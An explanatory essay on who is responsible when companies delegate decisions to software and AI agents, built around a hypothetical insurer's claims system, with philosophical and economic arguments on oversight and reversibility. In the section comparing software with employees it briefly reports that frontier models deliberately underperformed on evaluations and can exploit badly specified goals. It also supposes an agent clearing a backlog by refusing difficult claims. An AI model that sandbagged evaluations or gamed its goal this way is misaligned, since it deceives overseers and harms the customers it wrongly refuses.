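# Corporate responsibility for delegating decisions to algorithms

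## What a company hands over when it automates a decision

A company can act only through others. Its directors, managers and employees set prices, hire staff and pay bills using authority that somebody else in the company has granted them. Delegation means giving a person or a system the authority to make a decision or take an action on the company's behalf. Companies now delegate much of this authority to software. *Digital responsibility as responsible organizing* (Obwegeser, Peškova and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that recommend who receives credit, allocate work on platforms and determine who is eligible for public services. Most recently, companies have begun delegating to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through tools, accounts or other software.

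A decision is automated when software determines its content, whether or not a person formally approves it. If a manager signs two hundred software recommendations without opening a file, the software has still made those decisions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. By this standard, a company delegates when it lets a program refuse insurance claims, since the program exercises a power that used to belong to somebody, whereas a spreadsheet that adds up a column only performs a task.

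A hypothetical insurer receives 200,000 claims a year, for burst pipes, dented cars and stolen bicycles, and employs 60 claims handlers. A handler reads each file, decides whether the policy covers the loss, sets the payout and releases the money. The insurer then buys a system that can do all of this.

### Degrees of delegation

The insurer can use the system in four ways, each delegating more than the last. The software can suggest a sum and leave the decision to the handler. It can make the decision but need a handler's approval before any money moves or any refusal goes out. It can make a decision that takes effect after a set time, such as a day, unless a handler stops it. Or it can act alone, in which case handlers learn of the result only if they check a log.

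Approval and veto differ in what happens when the handler does nothing. If a claim needs the handler's approval, an absent or overworked handler holds it up, but if the handler only has a veto, the claim goes through.

Engineers have drawn up scales of automation for decades. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and has ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels based on the role that the user keeps. An operator directs everything and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature for a consequential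 step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies by risk the agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted this scale. A right of veto has no level of its own and would fall somewhere between approver and observer.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice its developer makes, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So an insurer cannot plead that its system became too good to supervise, because someone chose how much autonomy to give it.

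Human approval is a less reliable check than it appears. Feng and colleagues do not settle how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping, or how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. At the insurer, a system that refers only the difficult claims to a handler also decides which claims are difficult. Feng and colleagues add that an agent that can earn revenue alone carries similar risks to one that needs only a single click first.

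Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale from human to computer because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He puts automation and control on two separate axes. A surgical robot and an airbag are both highly automated, but the robot gives the surgeon finer control of the incision, while the airbag leaves nobody time to intervene. He warns of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail. The user manual did not describe the system, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Shneiderman notes that even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels of automation "more seriously than were expected".

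Shneiderman argues from examples rather than measurements, but *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, reports findings consistent with his view. Participants who wanted the AI to lead also preferred more automation, but wanting to collaborate with it was not linked to that preference. Many described work in which the AI does large parts of the job and a person keeps authority over the decisions that matter. These are individuals' wishes about their own tasks, so they show that people can separate automation from human control, but not that companies do. If the insurer's system pays small claims alone, under a spending cap, with readable logs and a team that samples them, people may control it better than they would by approving every claim at twenty seconds each.

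A company can also delegate a decision to a system that only gives advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from practical influence: a system may have technical access beyond its authorization, or may sway the person who holds the right to decide. If an insurer's claims handlers accept the sum a system suggests in nearly every file, the insurer has delegated more than its organization chart shows. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) borrows an older distinction between formal and real authority and examines whether the output goes to the worker who does the task and may act on it, or to a supervisor who holds the formal power.

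### The choices behind the system

Telling a customer that "the system" refused a claim leaves out the people whose choices led to the refusal. The head of claims proposed automating the decisions, and the board agreed to pay for it. A purchasing manager chose the supplier and signed a contract that may or may not have included a right to inspect the records. Someone in finance decided not to replace claims handlers who left. A year later, an operations manager who was pleased with the results allowed the system to refuse claims that it could previously only pay. Someone is responsible for each of these choices, and most will be recorded in dated memos.

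The last choice, to widen the authority, is the easiest to make without noticing. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI systems, describes a paradox of adoption in which checking the AI becomes harder to justify, yet more important, as the AI becomes more capable. Teams under pressure to deliver resist extra checks just when the system seems to work well. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field, so the mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

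Using suppliers increases the number of companies involved in a decision. One firm provides a model, another assembles the product, a platform sets rules and the insurer runs the service. Obwegeser and colleagues describe the result as "responsibility handoffs", in which every party endorses the ethical principles but places accountability with someone else. *Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, advises managers to settle the division of responsibility in their contracts and not to use the technology as an excuse. This is sound advice, but a contract between two companies does not show the customer whom to contact. Philosophers disagree about whether some harm still falls into a "responsibility gap", where nobody had the control and knowledge that blame usually requires.

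### How software differs from an employee

The insurer's 60 handlers each have their own habits. A handler who misreads the clause on water damage makes the mistake only in their own files, and a colleague may well catch it, whereas software that misapplies the clause does so in every file where the clause applies until somebody notices. Consistency is much of what the insurer paid for, but it applies to errors as well as correct rules. Managers also have to work out how many automated decisions one person can watch. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with span of control, the old question of how many workers a manager can supervise, and note that the answer depends on the task and on how many errors the organization can tolerate.

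The speed of AI systems makes them harder to supervise. Bara gives the example of a twenty-page report that an AI system generates in seconds and a person needs hours to check. Reviewing it also takes the skills that the company hoped to need less of, because the errors appear in fluent prose. Bara argues that polished work needs more scrutiny but tends to get less.

Automated decisions can also be opaque. A handler can give reasons for a refusal, even if they are not always the real ones. *Towards an Equitable Digital Society* (Elliott, Price and colleagues, 2021) points out that in financial services, it may be difficult to reconstruct afterwards whether a machine-learning system's decision was fair. Its example of a hidden weakness is from the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when several algorithms stopped working because their designers had calibrated them in a different period and they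 could not adapt to the strain.

Employees also question or resist some instructions. Management theorists call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them the zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues write that for current AI systems, this zone covers whatever doesn't trigger a safety filter or breach a system instruction. A claims handler told to refuse every claim from one postcode might ask why, whereas software may simply comply. But employees have their own interests and may hide things from their employer, while most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Tomašev and colleagues qualify this claim by noting that a system can exploit a badly specified goal, and that frontier language models have deliberately underperformed on evaluations in controlled experiments.

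Lastly, software has no liability of its own. Bara, writing as a management researcher and not a lawyer, says that nobody can hold an AI system accountable in any meaningful organizational or legal sense. The insurer can warn, retrain or dismiss a handler, and she knows it, but it can only reconfigure a program or stop using it. Any consequences fall on people and companies.

Software is not always a worse delegate than a person. Tomašev and colleagues expect monitoring to be easier for routine work, but they expect the cost of assurance to make people cheaper for some high-consequence work. *From Automation to Augmentation* also cites an economic result that an employer who wants the remaining staff to exercise judgment may have reason not to delegate to a more accurate AI, because delegation weakens their incentive to invest in that judgment.

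### Corporate digital responsibility

Companies have long professed corporate social responsibility, a commitment to social and ecological causes beyond their own profit. In *Corporate digital responsibility*, a paper the *Journal of Business Research* accepted in 2019, Lobschat, Mueller and colleagues proposed a counterpart for technology. Corporate digital responsibility is the values and norms a company adopts for designing, buying and using digital technology and data. The norms cover four stages: creating the technology and capturing data, operating it and making decisions with it, inspecting its effects, and refining or retiring it.

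Lobschat and colleagues argue for a separate concept because digital technology grows exponentially, people can hardly avoid it, and it is malleable, so its uses emerge only after release. Malleability makes a stronger case for separate norms than growth and pervasiveness, which show that the subject is large. By changing a setting, the insurer can turn a system it bought to pay small claims into one that refuses large ones, and no review at the time of purchase would have covered that.

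The concept adds fairly concrete duties for delegated decisions. A company that merely buys a system must examine it on ethical grounds before choosing it, and cannot leave the responsibility with the maker. Its norms should provide for clear ownership, a way to intervene in the decision process and correct unwanted outcomes, and a way to retire a system without being locked into it. One concern listed in the paper's worked example, a wearable health device, is that nobody can retire the technology once insurers require it for coverage.

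The concept has no binding force. Lobschat and colleagues decline to promote any particular set of values, and each company writes its own norms. Elliott and colleagues, who favor the idea, counted more than 160 sets of ethical AI principles in 2021, none of them compulsory at the time, and thought they caused more confusion than guidance. Some binding law has followed, including the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since 2024 and applies in phases.

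Obwegeser and colleagues, who want to rebuild the concept rather than discard it, hold that principles fail "at the point of implementation". They attribute many failures to unclear decision rights, incentives that favor speed, conflicts at the boundaries between firms and thin monitoring after launch, and few to ignorance of the principles. A charter can promise fair treatment without specifying whether the insurer's duty supervisor may switch off the claims system on a Sunday. They ask who has the authority to delay or stop a deployment, which documents it requires and how exceptions work. If companies leave these questions unsettled, they expect "ethics washing", a visible commitment that changes nothing in practice. One of the four papers in Schrödter's (2026) dissertation, *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, is about this contrast between substantive and symbolic communication.

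One objection is that heavy governance slows innovation and favors large firms that can afford compliance departments. Obwegeser and colleagues partly concede this and would scale the review to how severe, widespread and irreversible the harm could be. They argue from well-known scandals and do not measure how often principles fail for these reasons. Still, they ask who may stop a deployment, and a company can check whether it is able to name that person.

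### Reversal, control and accountability

Managers tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the company can reverse the delegation, whether people control the system while it is in use, and who is responsible for what it does.

Human control means that identifiable people can detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and undo the result while that still matters. Human oversight is weaker and means assigning people to monitor a system and intervene. It amounts to control only under conditions like those in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a decision and can face consequences for it.

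A company can have accountability for automated decisions without control over them, or the reverse. Suppose the insurer makes its head of claims answerable for every refusal, but only the supplier can see or change the rules. Bara's first principle, that every AI output has a named human owner, would make her the named owner without giving her any control. At another insurer, handlers might overrule and halt the system every day, even though nobody has decided who would face consequences for a bad month.

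A reversible action is a single decision or act whose effects the company can undo at a known cost and within a known time. Tomašev and colleagues use the term in this sense when they class drafting an email as reversible, and sending it, deleting a database or executing a trade as irreversible. Preparation can make more actions reversible. Shneiderman notes that after trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, market managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage. Some effects remain even after a decision is corrected. The insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim and pay it with interest, but the customer will still have spent the winter under a leaking roof.

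A delegation is reversible if the company can withdraw the system's authority and do the work another way. This is separate from whether the system's individual actions can be reversed. The insurer might be able to correct any single claim but still depend on the system, because its claims handlers have left, the supplier holds the data in its own format and nobody remembers how to price a claim for a burst pipe. Or it might be able to withdraw the system's authority within an hour but have no way to recall the thousands of refusal letters already sent.

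A company's ability to withdraw an algorithm therefore depends on its fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, data and tools it keeps so that people can take the work back. Skills may be the hardest of these to monitor. Drawing on research in aviation and health care, Bara expects experienced staff to catch the system's errors well at first, then to catch fewer over months of reduced practice without anyone noticing the decline. An emergency off-switch does not replace fallback capacity, because someone still has to settle the claims that arrive after the system is shut down.

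## Philosophical arguments about who answers for a delegated decision

Philosophers have asked what people may hand over to a machine and who is responsible when the machine makes a mistake. Most write about robots, weapons and self-driving cars. Their arguments also apply to an insurer's claims system, though sometimes with a different result.

### The power to decide what to delegate

AI4People, a European initiative, set up a committee under the philosopher Luciano Floridi to propose principles for AI. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) condensed 47 principles from six earlier documents into five. Four of the five come from medical ethics, and one of those four, autonomy, covers delegation.

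Floridi and colleagues start from the premise that human choice has value in itself, at least for significant decisions. People who adopt AI willingly give up some of that choice, though other considerations, such as efficacy, may sometimes outweigh the loss. Floridi and colleagues conclude that people may delegate decisions but should always keep the power to choose which ones to make themselves, and should be able to override any delegation. They call this a "decide-to-delegate" model and give the example of a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the airplane.

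*Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, an earlier draft by two members of the group, Cowls and Floridi, is more permissive. It lets people cede a decision when interests such as efficiency outweigh the loss of control, whereas the published version requires "overriding reasons, such as efficacy". The insurer could defend its claims system under the draft by pointing to the wages it saves, but under the published version it would arguably have to show that the system settles claims better.

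The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 say that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, wondered whether anyone could violate such a principle. Interviewed for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), he asked what decision an AI system could make that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. If building a system and switching it on counts as delegation, the principle forbids nothing.

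Greene's solution is to read the principle as requiring a conscious choice. The person directing a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has agreed to let the robot determine this. On this reading, the insurer violates the principle if its handlers gradually come to accept every sum the software suggests without anyone having decided that the software should set the payouts.

When a system is flexible, it is harder to establish that anyone consciously chose to delegate a particular decision. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it. Greene asked, "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An AI agent told to clear a backlog of claims might do so by refusing the difficult ones, and it is unclear whether anyone delegated that decision.

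Greene's remark does not affect the other half of the principle, that people should be able to override a delegation. A company can delegate consciously and later find that it cannot take the work back. But Floridi and colleagues require only that people can override a delegation "in principle", a weak condition that the insurer could always meet by hiring and training 60 new handlers, given enough time and money. The comparison with the pilot suggests a stronger condition, because the pilot is already in the cockpit and knows how to fly.

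The principle also does not settle who is to blame for a bad result. Floridi and colleagues want people to have a way to seek redress, with accountability clearly assigned to people or organizations, and they want boards to be better able to take responsibility for their companies' AI. But they do not explain what would make it fair to blame any particular person.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes it is not fair to blame anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

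1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine meets these conditions as long as it works as the manual describes. If it has a flaw, responsibility passes to the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behavior and the operator cannot fully control it.
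4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has better information than the supervisor or would cost too much to watch.
5. Therefore, nobody can justly be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had adjusted its own program to suit the building. Because such a system learns by trial and error, Matthias regards its mistakes as a necessary part of learning, not as product flaws. He considers it unrealistic to give up these machines and concludes that people must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

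The argument covers fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Matthias says that people can inspect and correct the rules in expert systems, an older kind of AI that stores knowledge as explicit statements. If the insurer's software follows a badly written rule about water damage, somebody wrote that rule, so there is no responsibility gap. A company can also stop a model from learning after release, although it may still be unable to read what the model has learned.

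The claim that nobody can supervise the machine is also weaker for companies. Matthias describes a system that detects lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. Demanding a human check there would be pointless, since the machine is used because no pathologist is available. The insurer, however, had 60 handlers when it bought its system. If nobody has time to check refusals now, that is because the company chose not to replace the handlers who left, so it can hardly use their absence as an excuse.

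Matthias also dismisses reliability statistics, because they cannot rule out an error in a particular case. But the person who decides whether to deploy a system does not need to foresee each error. If a trial shows that the software wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred, the head of claims can expect about 2,000 wrong refusals among 200,000 claims a year. She knows enough to decide whether that is acceptable and what the insurer should do for those customers. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is arguably the main point for a company that delegates decisions.

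### Responsibility for the choice to delegate

In her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) agrees with Matthias that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. She denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. She argues that the system acts as a proxy for its principals, the people who took part in the decision to delegate. The harm is therefore attributable to them, even if they have since lost control of the details.

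Porter takes the concept of attributability from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and separates it from blame. If a harm is attributable to someone, others may judge her conduct in light of it, but they may find that she did nothing wrong. Porter counts as principals both the person who delegates on the ground and the people who designed, constrained and approved the system. Principals deserve blame if they were negligent, or if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and had no purpose that justified imposing it.

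Porter gives the example of a care home whose robots help residents to stand up. The robots' developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter considers the injury attributable to the people who chose to use the robot and to its developers, even if none of them was careless. Helping residents and sparing staff heavy lifting might well justify the risk, in which case nobody would be to blame.

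At the insurer, the principals include the operations manager who first let the system refuse claims and the people who designed and approved it. They would have to defend their purpose as well as their diligence. Paying claims sooner is a fairly good reason to expose customers to some risk of error. Saving wages is a weaker reason, because the insurer keeps the savings while its customers bear the risk.

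A defender of Matthias could object that Porter waives the conditions of control and knowledge whenever people fail to meet them. She can answer much of this objection with her distinction, because under it nobody becomes blameworthy merely by delegating. The principals also controlled whether to delegate.

Others spread responsibility more widely. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an article by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, adds a practical difficulty to Matthias's argument. So many people build and run a system that each may deserve only a small share of the blame. Goetze responds by asking who should take responsibility after a harm. Parents apologize and make amends for a child's behavior even when they could not have prevented it. The developers of a loan system and the bank employees who run it have a similar relationship to its decisions, which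 Goetze calls moral entanglement. They should explain the decisions, apologize for errors and fix them, and replace the system if they cannot explain it. A company can do all this before anyone has settled who is to blame. The approach depends on people's willingness to take responsibility, and Goetze offers it as a complement to legal and professional rules.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, treat responsibility as a role that people and artificial agents share. This view is risky for a company to adopt because software cannot be held liable, so nobody would bear its share. Porter thinks future systems might carry marginal responsibility, but current ones are not moral agents. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces responsibility gaps to the habit of blaming "the model" for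 what people decided earlier about its data, training and release.

When several people are each responsible for part of a decision, there may be nobody who can defend the whole decision. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) describes a rejected job applicant. The data scientist, software supplier, recruiter, manager and compliance officer can each explain their own contribution, but none of them can account for the rejection. Heilbrunn therefore distinguishes accountability from auditability, which means only that someone can reconstruct how a decision was made.

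He also claims that the better companies become at auditing decisions, the harder it is to find anyone responsible for them. He supports this with invented examples and readings of Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The claim seems doubtful as a general rule, since a good log can also show who approved a change. His distinction is still useful without that claim, because the insurer could have a complete record of a refusal but no employee able to defend it.

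### Tracking and tracing in one refused claim

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to prevent responsibility gaps by specifying what control requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote for the debate on autonomous weapons but intended their account to apply more widely. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

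The tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose a customer comes home after three weeks away to find her kitchen flooded. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. A burst pipe caused the flood, but the insurer's system refuses her claim. The developers trained the system on old claims, in which most damage reported late came from slow leaks, so it learned to treat a late report as a sign of a slow leak.

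Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The insurer's system is responding to the delay in reporting, not the cause of the damage, if it would have paid for the same burst pipe had the claimant reported it at once, and would also have paid for a slow leak reported promptly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results while tracking the wrong property. The insurer's system could likewise be right about most claims and still fail the tracking condition.

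The condition does not specify whose reasons the system must track. They may be those of its designers, its users or lawmakers, and they may be bad reasons. If the head of claims wanted to refuse late reports to save money, the system would be doing what she intended. It could then be under meaningful human control, and she would clearly be responsible for the refusal, which would be a deliberate wrong. A company therefore cannot prove that its system is fair by showing that people control it.

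Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose an engineer at the supplier knows how heavily the system weighs delay, but assumes that handlers review every refusal. The head of claims knows that customers will hold her responsible, but wrongly believes that the system takes account of the plumber's report. Neither of them both understands the system and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap.

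Their account also suggests remedies. The supplier should make it feasible for users to check how the system behaves, and the head of claims has a duty to check. The insurer can also keep the system away from cases it handles badly, for instance by sending every claim on an empty house to a human handler. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars if the cars cannot safely mix with cyclists.

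The account requires a system to respond to reasons with reliability above a "reasonable threshold", but leaves the threshold vague, so somebody has to set it for each use. Its formal definition of tracing mentions only understanding, so an engineer with no power over the insurer's settings might satisfy it. Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A company should apply this stricter version, since understanding alone would not have helped the customer.

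### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that there might be nobody to blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that the blame may fall on the wrong person. She studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed, including the cases of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner. In a moral crumple zone, people attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had only limited control over the automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

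A company can create such a position without meaning to. Suppose the insurer requires human approval for every decision and allows twenty seconds for each. Approving 200,000 claims a year would take about 1,100 hours, less than one full-time job, so one handler could sign for everything that 60 people used to decide. When the customer with the flooded kitchen complains, the insurer can truthfully reply that a person approved the refusal. It can also discipline the handler for missing the burst pipe, even though she had only the formal power to stop the refusal and no time to find a reason to.

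On Porter's account, this handler is arguably not a principal, because she approved individual claims but had no part in the decision to delegate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether she understood the system and was in a position to act on what she knew. If she had the file, the training, enough time and permission to refuse, and still did not look, she would deserve some of the blame, so Elish's concept does not excuse every operator. Elish's cases are also high-profile accidents, which show that such misattribution happens but not how often in ordinary companies.

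### What the arguments assume about overseers

All of these accounts depend on facts about the people who supervise machines. Human oversight does not always amount to control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that this is particularly true when a system's pace and scale far exceed human abilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual obstacles: operators have too little information and time, and they tend to accept the automated system's output. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous situation is when people are told to sit there because the system works 99% of the time.

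Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who rely on computers may feel less responsible for the outcome, an effect researchers have tried to measure. They note that some forms of legal liability require much less control than moral blame does, so a court may find someone liable even when philosophers would say no one is morally to blame.

Philosophical argument can show that the handler needs time, information and authority before it is fair to blame her, but not whether she would notice the burst pipe if she had two minutes instead of twenty seconds, or whether she would overrule the software after it had been right about the previous three hundred claims.

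## How to test whether a delegation can be taken back

Suppose the insurer's claims system starts refusing valid claims and the board wants people to settle them again. Whether the insurer can switch back depends on the staff, records and exit rights it kept when it automated, and these cost money from the first day. The insurer therefore has to decide how much to spend on keeping the change reversible before it knows whether it will need to reverse it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first for roads and forests.

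### The option value of waiting

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners in such cases often replace each uncertain benefit with its average and pick the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible choices too often, even for planners indifferent to risk.

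The shortcut fails because it ignores the chance to learn more before deciding. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. Nobody yet knows what the forest's ecological services are worth. The owner can wait to find out whether they are valuable enough to justify keeping the forest, but clearing it now gives up that choice.

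Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model that he and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. Let X be the future payoff if a project goes ahead and Y the payoff if it does not. Both are unknown today, and E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The option value is then:

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

If two options have uncertain payoffs X and Y, someone who learns the payoffs before choosing gets E[max(X, Y)] on average, while someone who must choose using only the expected payoffs gets max(E[X], E[Y]). The first amount is never smaller, because a person who learns the payoffs can always ignore them and make the choice she would have made without them.

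Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their example, a firm can build a widget factory now or wait a period to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. They compare this opportunity to a call option, the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher shows that the two models are formally equivalent, and adds that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting.

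We can set out the insurer's choice in the same way, using invented figures in millions of euros and ignoring interest. If the insurer automates irrevocably, it dismisses its handlers and saves 3 now. Later it gains 10 if the system is good and loses 20 if it is bad. If it runs a pilot and keeps its staff, it saves only 1 now. It still gains 10 later if the system is good, but it can withdraw a bad system with no gain or loss. The insurer thinks there is a 30% chance the system is bad.

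| | Now | Later, if good (70%) | Later, if bad (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable automation | 3 | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Pilot with staff retained | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The pilot is worth twice as much, although it saves less at the start. If p is the chance of a bad system, irrevocable automation is worth 13 − 30p and the pilot 11 − 10p, so irrevocable automation is worth more only if p is below 10%. At 5%, irrevocable automation is worth 11.5 and the pilot 10.5, and the insurer would be wasting money by keeping the staff.

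These figures assume that the pilot reveals whether the system is any good. If the insurer never checks the refusals, it has to decide on the averages again. Going ahead has an expected value of 1 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), so the insurer goes ahead, and the pilot is worth 2 in total, less than the 4 from automating at once. By Fisher's formula, the information is worth 6. A pilot that exposes only some bad systems falls in between and beats immediate automation only if it catches more than a third of them. An insurer that calls its first year a pilot but samples no refusals therefore pays for an option without getting the information it needs to use it.

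The pilot remains the better choice even if withdrawing a bad system costs money, until that cost reaches about 13 million. The OECD similarly notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back with different ecological features.

The size of option values in practice is unclear. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, being able to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay on average. Neither study is about companies or software. The insurer may well gain more from a good estimate of its error rate than from a refined calculation of option value.

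Economists also disagree about how far the principle extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. This matters because delegation can be partial, as when an insurer automates 40% of its claims. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the principle holds more widely than economists generally recognize. It identifies an exception when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

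### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

The insurer in the example learns the truth while it can still withdraw, but in practice it may not learn the truth until withdrawal has become expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

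In the system's first month, the insurer could switch it off within hours, but would have only a handful of complaints to judge it by. By the time the insurer has a reliable error rate, perhaps after three years, most of the handlers who could take the work back will have left.

Collingridge used "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When a company cannot estimate this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. An insurer that automates claims for bicycles first, then cars, then burst pipes works in smaller units than one that replaces the whole department at once.

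Forecasts can make a delegation harder to take back. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expand supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. Similarly, an insurer that expects its software to handle nearly every claim could stop recruiting handlers, and then have to give the software nearly every claim because there is nobody else to decide them.

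A whole market can also become hard to reverse, even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Which side wins depends on chance, and it need not be the better one. After that, a small reward would not persuade any single driver to switch.

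Arthur's model applies the same reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell claims software. Half of all insurers prefer A's product and half prefer B's, and they buy in random order. An insurer values its preferred product 2 points more than the other, but each customer a product already has adds 0.1 points to its value for the next buyer. Once B has over 20 more customers than A, even insurers that prefer A are better off with B, so every later buyer chooses B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make this lock-in more likely.

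Arthur's model fits claims software imperfectly because he assumes that the technologies are open to all and that nobody sets their prices strategically, whereas a software supplier can offer a cheap first year and charge heavily later. A rival could also pay customers to switch, which would weaken the lock-in. The model still explains how an insurer can end up with no alternative supplier without making a bad choice itself.

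### A test in six layers

A company needs more than an off-switch to take back a delegated decision. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides the capacity to intervene into four parts, which are technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A company can have the legal authority to stop a system but lack the other three.

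A more complete test covers six layers: the single action, the person affected, staff skills, data and records, supplier contracts, and competitive pressure. At each layer, the company needs evidence that it can reverse the delegation, an estimate of the cost, and a measurement of how long the reversal takes. Strong results in one layer do not make up for weak results in another. If the insurer can stop the system in an hour but needs seven months to recover its data, a full reversal will take at least seven months.

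To test whether individual decisions can be reversed, the insurer can take fifty past decisions and ask staff to reverse them in the live system. For each refused claim, they would reopen it, pay it, correct the record and notify anyone who had received the wrong information. The insurer should also include overpayments, because asking a customer to return money is harder than sending it. The cost is staff time plus any money the insurer cannot recover, and the time needed is that of the slowest reversal. Holding refusal letters for 24 hours can make reversal much easier, because a handler who spots a fault on the same day can stop them all before they go out.

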